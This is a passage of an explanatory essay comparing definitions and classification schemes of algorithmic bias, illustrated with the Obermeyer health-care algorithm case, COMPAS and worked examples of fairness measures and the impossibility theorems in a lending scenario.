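In another of ISO/IEC's examples, a university hires people with relevant qualifications far more often than their share of the population would suggest. They might be 2% of the population and 100% of those hired. ISO/IEC call this policy biased but say it can be fair, as long as the university does not discriminate against particular demographics when it determines which qualifications are relevant. The moral judgement therefore moves to the choice of qualifications, where an engineer might mistake it for a detail of the job description.

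*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* raises two further worries. People may mistake a descriptive use of "biased" for an accusation, and if the word loses its negative connotation, a strong social norm against discrimination may weaken. The second risk grows as the first shrinks, because the misunderstanding occurs only while the word still sounds like an accusation. Both are predictions about how people react to a word, so experiments could test them.

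A moral definition of bias can also obscure how a system makes decisions. Under Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition, an employer that sincerely believes its preference for women is fair could advertise its hiring system as free from bias. A man who narrowly missed a job might never learn that gender had counted.

### Bias as departure from a standard

Several philosophers have looked for a definition that fits both uses. Danks and London define bias as deviation from a standard, which can be statistical, moral, legal or of another kind. They observe that women make up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists in the United States. Both professions are statistically biased relative to the population. Whether either is morally biased depends on what a just distribution would be and on what caused the actual one.

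On this view, a claim that a system is biased is incomplete, or "uninformative" as Danks and London put it, unless it names the standard. Their definition is as neutral as ISO/IEC's, but a system can be biased under one and not the other. Rejecting every applicant departs from the standard of hiring qualified people, so it is biased by that standard. Marking people down for poor payment records need not be biased if the standard is accurate prediction.

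Sometimes no design satisfies every standard. Suppose a self-driving car must endanger either its passengers or people outside. Some people think it should minimise the total number of casualties, while others think it may give extra weight to its passengers' safety. Danks and London conclude that someone will consider the car biased whatever its designers choose.

Fazelpour and Danks apply a similar definition to algorithms that universities use to predict which students will succeed. The same code could be unbiased at one university and biased at another. Although their definition of bias is neutral, they reject the idea that algorithms are value-free because they are mathematics. A developer has to choose a measure of success, and the choice can affect who benefits. If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, for example, an algorithm that predicts first-year grades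 may disadvantage them in admissions more than one that predicts second-year grades.

In *Bias*, Kelly distinguishes two senses of the word. In the pejorative sense, a biased person or decision systematically departs from a genuine norm, such as a referee's duty to be impartial. In the non-pejorative sense, something systematically departs from a standard of correctness without any blame attaching to it, as when a coin lands heads too often.

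Kelly's account helps explain why people who agree on the facts still accuse each other of bias. Someone who thinks gender should never count will call the weighted hiring system biased, while someone who thinks employers must make up for past exclusion may say the same of an unweighted one. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, adds that the account can explain why people see less bias in themselves than in others, because they judge their own conduct by their own norms and find that it complies.

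Some systematic departures from norms do not seem to be biases. Johnson gives the example of consistently mispronouncing the name "Gödel" as "girdle". Kelly's reviewer describes a basketball referee who always blames the attacking player for a certain kind of collision, although the defender is at fault under the rules. The referee makes this mistake equally often for both teams, so the reviewer considers the referee incompetent but not biased. Kelly replies that he is refining the concept for theoretical purposes, which allows some departure from ordinary usage in marginal cases.

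The reviewer is probably closer to ordinary usage, because people who call a referee biased usually mean biased towards a team. But by ISO/IEC's definition the referee is biased against attackers, since attackers, like a team, are a group.

### Bias as a response to uncertainty

Johnson defends a neutral account of bias, based on what biases do. Evidence usually fits more than one conclusion, and a bias systematically leads a person or machine towards one of them. For example, a shaded circle on a page can look like a bump because the visual system assumes that light comes from above. This assumption is usually right outdoors but wrong about a flat drawing.

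Johnson applies the idea to a woman called Mary, who is rejected by three graduate programmes in mathematics. One evaluator has written books arguing that women are worse at logical thinking. Another professes equality but feels, for reasons they could not defend if questioned, that Mary is less suitable. The third is software trained on records of past students who went on to successful careers. All three infer from Mary being a woman that she is unsuitable, so in Johnson's terms they share a bias. They make the inference in different ways, so changing the first evaluator's beliefs would not correct the software.

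This account covers both people and machines, but it does not separate good biases from bad ones, and Johnson accepts that doing so requires a further theory. Both credit programs are biased on this account, because neither a surname nor a payment record is conclusive evidence of what a borrower will do. Kelly objects in *In Defense of Bias* that many paradigmatic cases of bias are not best understood as responses to inconclusive evidence. For example, a judge who convicts someone despite conclusive evidence of innocence may well be biased.

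### Who may impose a moral definition?

People who choose a moral definition still have to decide whose morality it should express. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* discusses a bank whose algorithm lends less often to members of an ethnic minority. The gap disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history, but the minority does worse on these measures because of discrimination and other injustices in education, housing and work. Some people would call the algorithm unbiased because it accurately estimates the likelihood of repayment, while others would call it biased because it increases racial inequality in wealth.

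The paper treats a regulator's or campaigner's charge of bias as a moral demand, for example that the bank change its algorithm or compensate the people it refused. It argues that such a demand is permissible only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it. The bar for reasonable disagreement is high, because both sides must reason flawlessly from comparable evidence. Even so, the paper finds that the dominant accounts of algorithmic bias fail the test, because they rely on contested egalitarian ideas of justice. Under the paper's alternative definition, an algorithm is biased if its use would wrongly create or deepen an unjust inequality and nobody could reasonably dispute this. A program that marked down ethnic surnames would probably count as biased, but the bank's algorithm might not.

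This requirement protects the bank from a moral theory it can reasonably reject, but it protects the refused applicants less. When reasonable theories conflict, the bank has to follow only the least demanding one, so the refusals continue under a theory that the applicants could also reasonably reject. People may also reasonably disagree with the requirement itself. The argument is more convincing as a reason to keep a contested theory of justice out of the definition of "bias" than as a reason for the bank to keep its lending policy.

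## How the categories overlap and conflict

People who agree that a system is biased may still disagree about what kind of bias it has, because the three schemes sort biases by different properties. ISO/IEC sort mainly by whether a bias enters through the system's data, its engineering or the people who make decisions about the system. NIST sorts by whether a bias is in an institution, a computation or a person's thinking. Friedman and Nissenbaum sort by when and why a bias arises: before the system exists, in its design or in its use.

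Many differences between the three schemes are harmless because the schemes classify the same fault by different attributes. Fire inspectors could similarly record a house fire by the room where it started, by who or what caused it, or by whether it began before or after the last repairs, and "kitchen", "tenant" and "after" could all be true of one fire. Other differences are real conflicts, because two schemes describe a fault in incompatible ways or one has no category for it.

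The table matches the schemes on ten common faults, with the closest narrower heading in brackets.

| Fault | ISO/IEC | NIST | Friedman and Nissenbaum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes are common in a society | Human cognitive (societal) | Systemic (societal) | Preexisting (societal) |
| One person is prejudiced | Human cognitive (implicit, in-group) | Human (implicit) | Preexisting (individual) |
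| An institution's rules disadvantage a group | No clear heading | Systemic (institutional) | Preexisting (societal) |
| The data leave people out | Data (non-representative sampling) | Statistical (representation) | Depends on the reason |
| A stand-in measures the wrong thing | Data (labels) or engineering (features) | Statistical (measurement) | Technical (formalisation of human constructs) |
| Developers choose an unsuitable model | Engineering (algorithm selection) | Statistical (model selection) | Technical (decontextualised algorithms) |
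| The top of a list gets most of the attention | No clear heading | Human (ranking) | Technical (computer tools) |
| People trust the output too much | Human cognitive (automation) | Human (automation complacency) | No clear place |
| A system's decisions shape its next training data | No clear heading | Statistical (feedback loop) | Emergent by timing, but no subcategory fits |
| Users or circumstances change | No main heading | Statistical (emergent) | Emergent |

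The row on lists covers the airline reservation systems of the 1980s. Friedman and Nissenbaum traced part of these systems' bias to the small screen, a limit of the equipment. Schwartz and colleagues define ranking bias as a form of anchoring in which people assume the top results are the most relevant, which places the fault with the travel agent. The two labels can still lead to the same remedy. People seldom notice their own anchoring, so changing the display would probably work better than warning the agents about it.

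### Societal bias

ISO/IEC lists societal bias as one of nine human cognitive biases, NIST classes it as systemic, and Friedman and Nissenbaum class it as preexisting. "Preexisting" is compatible with either of the other labels because it only describes when the bias began. "Human cognitive" and "systemic" are harder to reconcile. ISO/IEC locates human cognitive bias in people's thinking, but systemic bias can persist without it. For example, an architect may have put a bank counter up a flight of stairs without considering wheelchair users, but the stairs still disadvantage them even when nobody at the bank is thinking about them.

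Neither organisation is quite consistent about this. ISO/IEC list societal bias as one of nine errors of thought, but elsewhere in the same document they write that "bias can be societal or statistical", which makes it one of two broad kinds. Schwartz and colleagues class societal and historical bias as systemic, but they describe societal biases as often being stereotypes, and they give seeing the world from a Western or European viewpoint as a common example of historical bias. Stereotypes and viewpoints are ways of thinking, so these examples would fit well under ISO/IEC's heading.

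The choice of category could affect how a bank responds to bias against a district that lenders avoided for decades. A manager who classifies the problem as one of human cognition may send the loan officers to a training course. If the officers were only following a written policy, the manager should have reviewed that policy instead, because the training will change little.

### Emergent bias

Friedman and Nissenbaum make emergent bias one of their three main categories, while NIST's chart lists it as one of 24 terms in the statistical branch. Schwartz and colleagues define both emergent bias and concept drift as the "use of a system outside the planned domain of application", although concept drift more often means a change in the relationship a model has learned.

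That definition covers only part of the 1996 idea. It fits a lending program that a bank designed for one city and then used in another, but not the residency match, which became unfair to couples as more of them applied. The administrators were still using the matching algorithm for its original purpose. The fault also wasn't statistical in any ordinary sense, since the algorithm drew no sample and estimated nothing.

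An engineer would also have trouble tracing the couples' problem to any of ISO/IEC's three groups of sources. The data were accurate, nobody needed to be prejudiced against couples, and the engineering decision had been sensible in the 1950s. ISO/IEC's guidance on treating unwanted bias covers external change and continuous monitoring, so an organisation that followed it might well notice the problem. But the organisation would then have to classify the problem under a heading such as requirements bias, which suggests that someone specified the system badly at the start.

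The 1996 category assigns responsibility better here, because it points to the people who run the system even if its designers did nothing wrong.

### Over-reliance on automated advice

ISO/IEC and NIST both treat excessive trust in a machine as a human bias, but NIST's glossary has three terms for it. Schwartz and colleagues define automation complacency as over-relying on automated systems or losing skills as a result. They define both annotator reporting bias and human reporting bias as people letting automation replace their own search for information. Two auditors who watched a loan officer accept every score could therefore record the same behavior under different terms.

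Selective adherence, another of NIST's terms, is easy to confuse with over-reliance. It means following automated advice only when it matches one's existing beliefs and stereotypes. Suppose one officer accepts all the software's scores, while another accepts low scores for self-employed applicants but overrides them for salaried ones. Hiding the score until the officers have formed their own opinions might help the first officer. For the second, the bank would need to compare how often officers override scores in each group.

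Over-reliance has no clear place in the 1996 scheme. It isn't preexisting bias, because it arises only once people use the system, and it isn't technical bias unless the designers did something to encourage it. It can be emergent bias if users know less than the designers assumed, as when people without legal training use the citizenship program to advise immigrants. But trained officers, the users the designers had in mind, can also stop checking scores that are usually right. Friedman and Nissenbaum could reply that trusting a machine too much is not in itself unfair discrimination, so their scheme need not include it. That reply is consistent, but it means the scheme leaves out a common way that a program's unfair output leads to an unfair decision.

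### The health-care algorithm

The failure of a US health-care algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for need fits several categories. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*, in Becker's Hospital Review, cites the Wall Street Journal in identifying the seller as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group.

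The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its predictions and the patients' later outcomes, data that outsiders seldom get. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk scores for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

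Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. If the score measured need equally well for both groups, their average health should have matched. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients therefore typically had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

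The cause was that the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. A simple comparison of averages would not have shown this, because Black patients cost more overall ($8,442 a year against $7,540) and had a slightly higher average risk score (52nd percentile against 50th). But they also had more active chronic conditions, 1.90 on average against 1.20, so the cost per condition was about $4,400 for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients. This measure is crude because some conditions cost more to treat than others. Still, Black patients also had fewer outpatient visits and more emergency visits, as one would expect of people with poorer access to routine care.

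Several labels are accurate, and each suggests a different remedy:

| Label | What went wrong | Remedy | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data bias (ISO/IEC) or statistical bias (NIST) | Cost was a poor measure of need | Predict illness as well as cost | The developer |
| Human cognitive bias, under requirements (ISO/IEC) | Someone treated cost and need as the same thing | Specify what "need" means | The developer and the health systems that buy the program |
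| Systemic bias (NIST) or preexisting bias (Friedman and Nissenbaum) | Black patients got less care for the same illness | Improve access to care | Health systems, insurers and governments |
| Human bias, under automation complacency (NIST) | Doctors may have trusted low scores | Show doctors the patient's conditions beside the score | Hospital managers |
| Technical bias (Friedman and Nissenbaum) | The design reduced need to a sum of money | Use several measures of health | The designers |

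"Emergent" is the only main category that fits badly, because health systems were using the program for its stated goal of identifying patients with complex health needs.

Published accounts of the case also stress different causes. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* emphasises the choice of a convenient proxy. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* calls the fault "label bias" and also examines the effect of the choice of input variables. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, point to an earlier cause, the systemic racism that kept Black patients from treatment. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests gaps in knowledge among the data scientists who chose the proxy, the compliance teams who could have audited it, and the clinicians who used the scores.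 These accounts are compatible, but a hospital that read only one of them might attribute the whole problem to others.

The developer's remedy had the quickest measurable effect. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the developer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. This reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that a study of one algorithm at one centre may not apply elsewhere. The size of the gap may well differ between hospitals, but the developer's national data make it unlikely that the bias was limited to this one.

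A better target would bring more Black patients into a programme that provides extra care, but it would not improve their access to ordinary care. Better access would eventually make cost a fairer measure of need, but until then the algorithm would still learn from the old records. The two remedies therefore complement each other, and anyone who gave the failure only one label would probably miss one of them.

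### Sorting by stage of development

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) offers a fourth scheme, which sorts biases by the stage of a machine-learning project at which they arise. It starts with two models that work poorly for women. One misses heart attacks in women because it was trained on too few examples, and collecting more records improves it. The other predicts who will be a suitable laboratory technician, and was trained on ratings that people gave to past candidates. Collecting more records of women does not improve this model, because the new records contain the same prejudiced ratings.

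The scheme has seven categories:

- **Historical bias:** the data describe the world accurately, but the state of the world leads the model to do harm.
- **Representation bias:** the data contain too little about some of the people on whom others will use the model.
- **Measurement bias:** a feature or label is a poor stand-in, or works differently for different groups.
- **Aggregation bias:** developers use one model for groups that need different ones.
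- **Learning bias:** a choice made in training widens differences in performance, as when developers shrink a model and it keeps mainly what it learned about common cases.
- **Evaluation bias:** the test data do not resemble the people who will encounter the system.
- **Deployment bias:** people use the system for a different problem from the one it was meant to solve, or interpret its output in ways the developers did not plan for.

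Suresh and Guttag also describe a project as a series of mathematical functions, which helps show why a remedy for one bias can fail to fix another. Let Y be what the developers want to know and Y′ the label they record. A measurement function t turns Y into Y′, and a sampling function s determines whose records the developers collect. The model learns a function f that predicts Y′. An evaluation function k then measures how good f is, and a decision function h combines the prediction with other information to produce an action.

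In the health-care case, Y is need, Y′ is cost, and the fault is in t. Suppose equally sick patients cost $10,000 a year in one group and $7,000 in another because the second group gets less care. If the developers double the number of records from the second group, they change s but not t. The model will predict the $7,000 cost more precisely, but the patients will be no better off. Replacing cost with a measure of illness would change t.

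This framework also gives a reason for caution about the new target. Suresh and Guttag note that discrimination can cause doctors to miss or misdiagnose illness more often in some groups. The new target counts diagnosed conditions, so it could understate need in the same groups as cost did, though to a lesser degree. Obermeyer and colleagues partly guarded against this by also examining laboratory results and vital signs, such as blood pressure. These depend less on a doctor's judgement, but patients who never see a doctor have no laboratory results either.

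The lifecycle scheme is probably the most useful of the four for an engineer, because it connects each fault to a step that someone can change. It is less detailed about institutions. Stairs to a bank counter, a discriminatory lending policy and unequal access to hospitals would all have to be classified as historical bias or as gaps in the data. Suresh and Guttag do not provide a checklist of remedies, because it could imply that a complete set of solutions exists.

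### Exclusive, complete and consistent?

The categories in each of these schemes can overlap. Suresh and Guttag say this about their own, and ISO/IEC warn that a system is likely to have several sources of bias, so finding one is unlikely to reveal the others. Overlap is reasonable in a checklist, but it is a problem for anyone counting biases, because a fault with three labels could be counted three times.

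The schemes are also incomplete, and the lifecycle scheme has already grown from six categories to seven. An earlier version, in Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), did not include learning bias. Additions like this make records from different years harder to compare. An organisation that switched to the newer version might report its first case of learning bias although its systems had not changed.

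A more serious difficulty is that some terms change their meaning from one scheme to another:

- **Aggregation bias** is the use of one model for unlike groups in Suresh and Guttag's scheme. In Barr and colleagues' account of ISO/IEC's heading on data aggregation, it is a false conclusion about individuals drawn from data about groups, which NIST calls the ecological fallacy.
- **Representation bias** results from non-random sampling in NIST's glossary. Suresh and Guttag also find it in perfectly random samples. If 5% of a population is pregnant, a random sample of 1,000 people will contain about 50 pregnant people, which may be too few for a model to learn from.
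- **Historical bias** is another name for systemic bias in NIST's text. Suresh and Guttag use it more narrowly, for harm that arises even when developers sample and measure the world perfectly.

Anyone who maps one scheme to another therefore has to compare definitions, because matching categories by name would produce errors. Suresh and Guttag do this carefully in their one link to the 1996 scheme, writing that preexisting bias "might map" to historical bias when it describes social stereotypes that appear in datasets. They also class data labelers' cognitive biases as measurement bias, whereas NIST's scheme would class them as human biases.

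Whether different people apply a scheme in the same way is something researchers can measure. They could give two auditors the same 100 faults, ask each to choose one main category, and see how often they agree. The raw figure flatters the scheme, because auditors would sometimes agree by chance. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

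Suppose two auditors classify the same 100 faults. Each calls 60 statistical, 20 systemic and 20 human, and they agree on 70. They would agree on 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 44% by chance, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44), or about 0.46, which is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

Careful auditors could still disagree, because one fault can belong in several categories. A fairer test would let them choose more than one category and would measure agreement on each separately. If they still disagreed about whether a fault was systemic, the definition of "systemic" would be too vague. Agreement would probably be lower on the narrower terms in NIST's glossary than on its three main categories, because some of those terms share a definition, which leaves auditors no basis for choosing between them.

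### One scheme or several?

The main argument for merging the schemes is that it would make communication clearer. Suppose two banks each report 100 faults to a regulator. The first uses ISO/IEC's categories and classifies 30 as human cognitive bias. The second uses NIST's and classifies 10 as human bias. The gap might exist only because 20 of the first bank's 30 cases are societal biases that the second bank would have called systemic, but the regulator could conclude that the first bank's staff have worse judgement. With one scheme, the regulator could compare the two banks, and researchers could tell which studies addressed the same problem.

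Shared terms also help within an organisation. Schwartz and colleagues recommend written policies that define the key terms, and warn that without them, bias management can become subjective and inconsistent. If a bank's data team and legal department use "historical bias" differently, they may leave a fault unfixed because each thinks the other is dealing with it.

The schemes classify bias in different ways, so a merged list that used only one of them would lose information. A list sorted only by component would again leave out the couples in the residency match. If the list were sorted only by timing, an engineer would learn that a bias arose in the design but not whether to look at the data or the model. Combining three main categories from each scheme would keep all the information, but it would produce 27 combinations (3 × 3 × 3), many of them rare or hard to interpret.

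The definitions also make the schemes harder to merge. Friedman and Nissenbaum have no category for harmless errors, such as the self-driving car confusing mailboxes with fire hydrants, so anyone merging the schemes would first have to decide whether to include such errors.

A common record seems more practical than a common set of categories. For each fault, an organisation could record what the system did, whom it affected, which component was involved, which rule or practice contributed, when the problem began, who has to act, and whether anyone considers the result unfair and why. For the health-care algorithm, it would record that the system gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients, that the label was cost, and that unequal access to care had lowered that cost. Readers could then apply whichever scheme suited their purpose. ISO and IEC already keep their terms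 in online databases, and NIST links the terms in its chart to a glossary, so software could add the corresponding terms to each record where the definitions match.

Such a record takes longer to complete than a single box, and busy staff may fill it in badly. To test it, an organisation could have two people independently complete a record for each of a few dozen past failures, then rewrite the questions on which they often disagreed. The field for who has to act deserves the most care, because even a correctly classified fault is likely to remain if nobody is responsible for fixing it.

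## How each definition changes what is measured

The numbers to compare when measuring bias depend on how the word is defined. Under ISO/IEC's definition, measuring bias means comparing how a system treats different groups, while under NIST's statistical category it means comparing the system's predictions with the truth. Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition also requires a judgement about whether a difference is unfair. The same lending model can look biased against a group by one measure, unbiased by another, and biased in the group's favour by a third.

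### The confusion matrix and five measures

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply to the bank for loans. If they all got one, 600 in A and 300 in B would repay, so the groups' base rates (the shares who would repay) are 60% and 30%. In both groups, the bank's model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

A confusion matrix sorts these decisions by whether they were right:

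| | A: approved | A: refused | B: approved | B: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 480 true positives (TP) | 120 false negatives (FN) | 240 TP | 60 FN |
| Would not repay | 80 false positives (FP) | 320 true negatives (TN) | 140 FP | 560 TN |

ISO/IEC begin their list of measures with the confusion matrix, followed by equalized odds, equality of opportunity, demographic parity and predictive equality. The table defines these four, along with predictive parity, another common measure:

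| Measure | What must be equal | Formula | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all applicants | 56% | 38% | Fails |
| Equality of opportunity | True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% | Holds |
| Predictive equality | False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 20% | Holds |
| Equalized odds | TPR and FPR | Both of the above | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | Holds |
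| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 86% | 63% | Fails |

Equality of opportunity measures whether people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups. Predictive equality measures the same thing for people who would not repay. Predictive parity measures whether approved applicants are equally likely to repay in both groups. Demographic parity compares approval rates among all applicants, whether or not they would repay.

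The harm from each kind of error depends on how the system is used. In lending, a "positive" is an approval, so a false negative means denying a loan to someone who would have repaid it. In criminal justice, a "positive" is usually a high-risk label, so a false positive can mean a harsher penalty for someone who would not have reoffended. Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a high-risk label can also benefit someone when officials use it to decide whom to help.

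The bank could not complete the matrix from its own records, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It would see that it approved 56% of A and 38% of B, and eventually that 86% of the approved borrowers in A and 63% of those in B repaid. Both rates are higher for A. To discover that the error rates are equal, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of the people its model refuses, most of whom would default.

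### The four-fifths rule

US agencies that enforce employment law have used a simpler test. As Schwartz and colleagues described it in 2022, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule concerns race, sex and ethnic groups in hiring, but the same arithmetic works for loans:

38% / 56% = 0.68

This is below 0.8, so the model fails. For it to pass, the bank would have to approve at least 448 people in B, 68 more than it does now.

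The rule compares only selection rates, so a more accurate model can score worse on it. A perfect model would approve exactly the people who would repay, 60% of A and 30% of B, for a ratio of 0.5. The bank's imperfect model comes closer to passing partly because it approves 140 people in B who will default.

The ratio also does not depend on sample size. If 50 people had applied from each group and the bank had approved 28 and 19, the ratio would again be 0.68. But if the bank were equally likely to approve people from either group, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time. With 1,000 applicants per group, approval rates of 56% and 50% would pass with a ratio of 0.89, although chance would produce a gap at least that large less than 1% of the time. Schwartz and colleagues report that US courts have therefore looked at statistical significance, but federal appeals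 courts disagree about whether a gap must also be large enough to matter in practice.

### What each framework would conclude

The model is biased by ISO/IEC's general definition, because it systematically approves a larger share of A than of B. But "people in B who would repay" are also a group in ISO/IEC's broad sense, and the model treats them the same as people in A who would repay. The definition therefore doesn't determine which groups to compare. An auditor would also have to ask about the bank's objectives. If the bank's only aim is to lend to people who will repay, the gap in approvals follows from that aim and counts as desired bias.

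An analyst looking for NIST's statistical bias would compare the model's predictions with who would repay. If each approval is read as a prediction that the person will repay, the model predicts that 56% of A will repay, four percentage points below the 60% who would, and that 38% of B will repay, eight points above the 30% who would. By this measure the model is biased in favour of B, the group that does worse under the four-fifths rule.

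An investigator looking for systemic bias would need to find out why only half as many people in B would repay, and whether the bank's practices contributed. An investigator looking for human bias could check whether loan officers override the model more often for one group. The confusion matrix contains no information on either point.

Under Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition, whether the model is biased depends on why it refused people. It might have refused them because of their debts or their surnames, and either rule could produce the same 2,000 decisions. If it used surnames, it is biased even though equalized odds holds. It is not biased if it used only debts and debt is a reasonable ground, even though it fails the four-fifths rule.

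### Why the measures conflict

The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS, a program that scores defendants in US courts on their risk of reoffending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, because black and white defendants labelled high risk reoffended at about the same rate.

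Both were right about the numbers. Chouldechova found that among 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal error rates.

The proof takes only a few steps. Let p be a group's base rate. In the loan example, true positives make up p × TPR of all applicants, and false positives make up (1 − p) × FPR. The ratio of wrong approvals to right ones is therefore:

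FP / TP = [(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × TPR]

PPV is the share of approvals that are right, so the same ratio is also (1 − PPV) / PPV. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's formula:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

If PPV and TPR are the same in two groups but p differs, FPR must differ too. The only exceptions are trivial, such as a model that never approves anyone who would default.

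Suppose the bank wants six in seven of its approvals in B to be correct, as in A, while still approving 80% of good borrowers. The formula gives a false positive rate for B of 3/7 × 1/6 × 0.8, or 5.7%. The bank would have to cut its bad loans in B from 140 to 40, which requires a model better at recognising them. Equalized odds would then fail, because the false positive rate in A would still be 20%. B's selection rate would drop from 38% to 28%, half of A's, so the bank would be further from passing the four-fifths rule.

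Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a related reason. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If the error rates are the same in both groups, the difference between their selection rates is:

(base rate of A − base rate of B) × (TPR − FPR) = 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18

This is the gap between 56% and 38%. To close it without changing the base rates, the bank would have to make the true positive rate equal the false positive rate, and a model that approves good and bad borrowers at the same rate is useless. The bank could instead match the selection rates by approving 180 more people in B, chosen at random from those it now refuses. But only about 17 of them would repay, and B's false positive rate would rise from 20% to 43%.

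*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. The first condition is calibration within groups. Of the people in each group who score 70%, for example, 70% should repay. The other two conditions, which concern balance, require both groups to have the same average score among people who would repay, and the same average score among people who would not.

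Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. Let x be the average score of people who would repay and y the average score of people who would not. If x and y are the same in both groups, then:

Group A: 0.6x + 0.4y = 0.6

Group B: 0.3x + 0.7y = 0.3

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which means the score predicts everyone's repayment perfectly. Otherwise, all three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues note that this applies to any method of assigning scores, including human judgement, so replacing the model with loan officers would not help.

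*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces such conflicts to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers found that several definitions of a fair educational or employment test could not all hold at once.

Unequal error rates can lead to unequal sentences. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and low-risk defendants the minimum. Suppose the maximum is three years and the minimum is one year, and the false positive rate is 40% in one group and 20% in another. Among people who would not reoffend, those in the first group would serve 0.4 years longer on average (2 × 0.2), or about five months.

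### What later work has relaxed

The theorems require exact equality, which few organisations need. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that even approximate versions of their conditions require approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) also found that the impossibility weakens smoothly as the conditions are loosened. The practical question is how much they must be loosened before they can be met together.

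In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues allowed gaps between groups of up to five percentage points in false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive value (PPV). They found that many combinations of these rates were then possible when the groups' base rates differed by less than 20 points.

The gap in the loan example is 30 points, but a more accurate model could stay within this tolerance. Suppose it approved 80% of good borrowers in both groups, and 7% of those who would default in A but only 2% in B. In A it would make 480 good loans and 28 bad ones, and in B it would make 240 good loans and 14 bad ones, so 94.5% of its approvals would be right in each group. The false positive rates would differ by only five points, but a tolerance in percentage points can allow a large ratio when the rates are small. Here, someone who would default would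 be three and a half times as likely to get a loan in A as in B. B's selection rate would also still be half of A's.

Bell and colleagues also tested 16 prediction tasks on five real datasets. In Taiwanese loan records, where the default rates of men and women differed by 3.3 points, they found selections that met all three conditions at every size they tried. For a German exam in Ukraine, where the rates for rural and urban students differed by 18.4 points, they found none. But they searched using the true outcomes, which a bank doesn't have when people apply, so their results show that a fair selection exists in many datasets but don't show that a bank could find it.

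Other researchers have changed the problem in different ways:

- Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, adjust a finished model's predictions to come as close as possible to demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together. In their experiments, all three improved with little loss of performance.
- *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) applies the conditions to two separate outputs. The scores must be calibrated, while the decisions based on them must have equal error rates. This avoids the impossibility, which concerns a single output.
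- *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) allows people's behaviour to respond to the decision rule. Equal error rates and predictive parity can then hold together, even when the groups face quite different costs.

The work on behaviour seems especially relevant to lending, because the bank's terms affect whether people repay. If fairer interest rates made the two base rates equal, the conflict would disappear. None of this work refutes the original theorems, and a bank using an ordinary model will usually still have to choose when its groups of borrowers have very different base rates.

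### What group averages miss

A bank cannot avoid the choice by reporting more measures. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite checklist is enough to certify a model as fair. Each measure detects only certain differences between groups, so two groups can match on every measure and still differ in some other way. For example, they might have the same average income but differ in how much incomes vary.

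In their proof, Matsui Smola and Smola treat any difference between the groups' data as possible unfairness, much as ISO/IEC's definition covers any difference in treatment. A difference that the measures miss might be trivial, such as shoe size. They also show that well-chosen additional measures reduce the largest difference that can go undetected, so a longer list of measures is still useful.

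More measures computed from the same matrix would not reveal systemic bias in the label. Suppose the bank charges people in B higher interest, and 150 of the 700 who would default would have repaid on ordinary terms. On those terms, B would have 450 good borrowers instead of 300. If the model approves 20% of the extra 150, as it does of the others who would default, it approves 270 of the 450, or 60%. Equality of opportunity then holds exactly for the bank's label but fails by 20 points for the fairer label, repayment on ordinary terms. The health-care algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for need had the same kind of fault.

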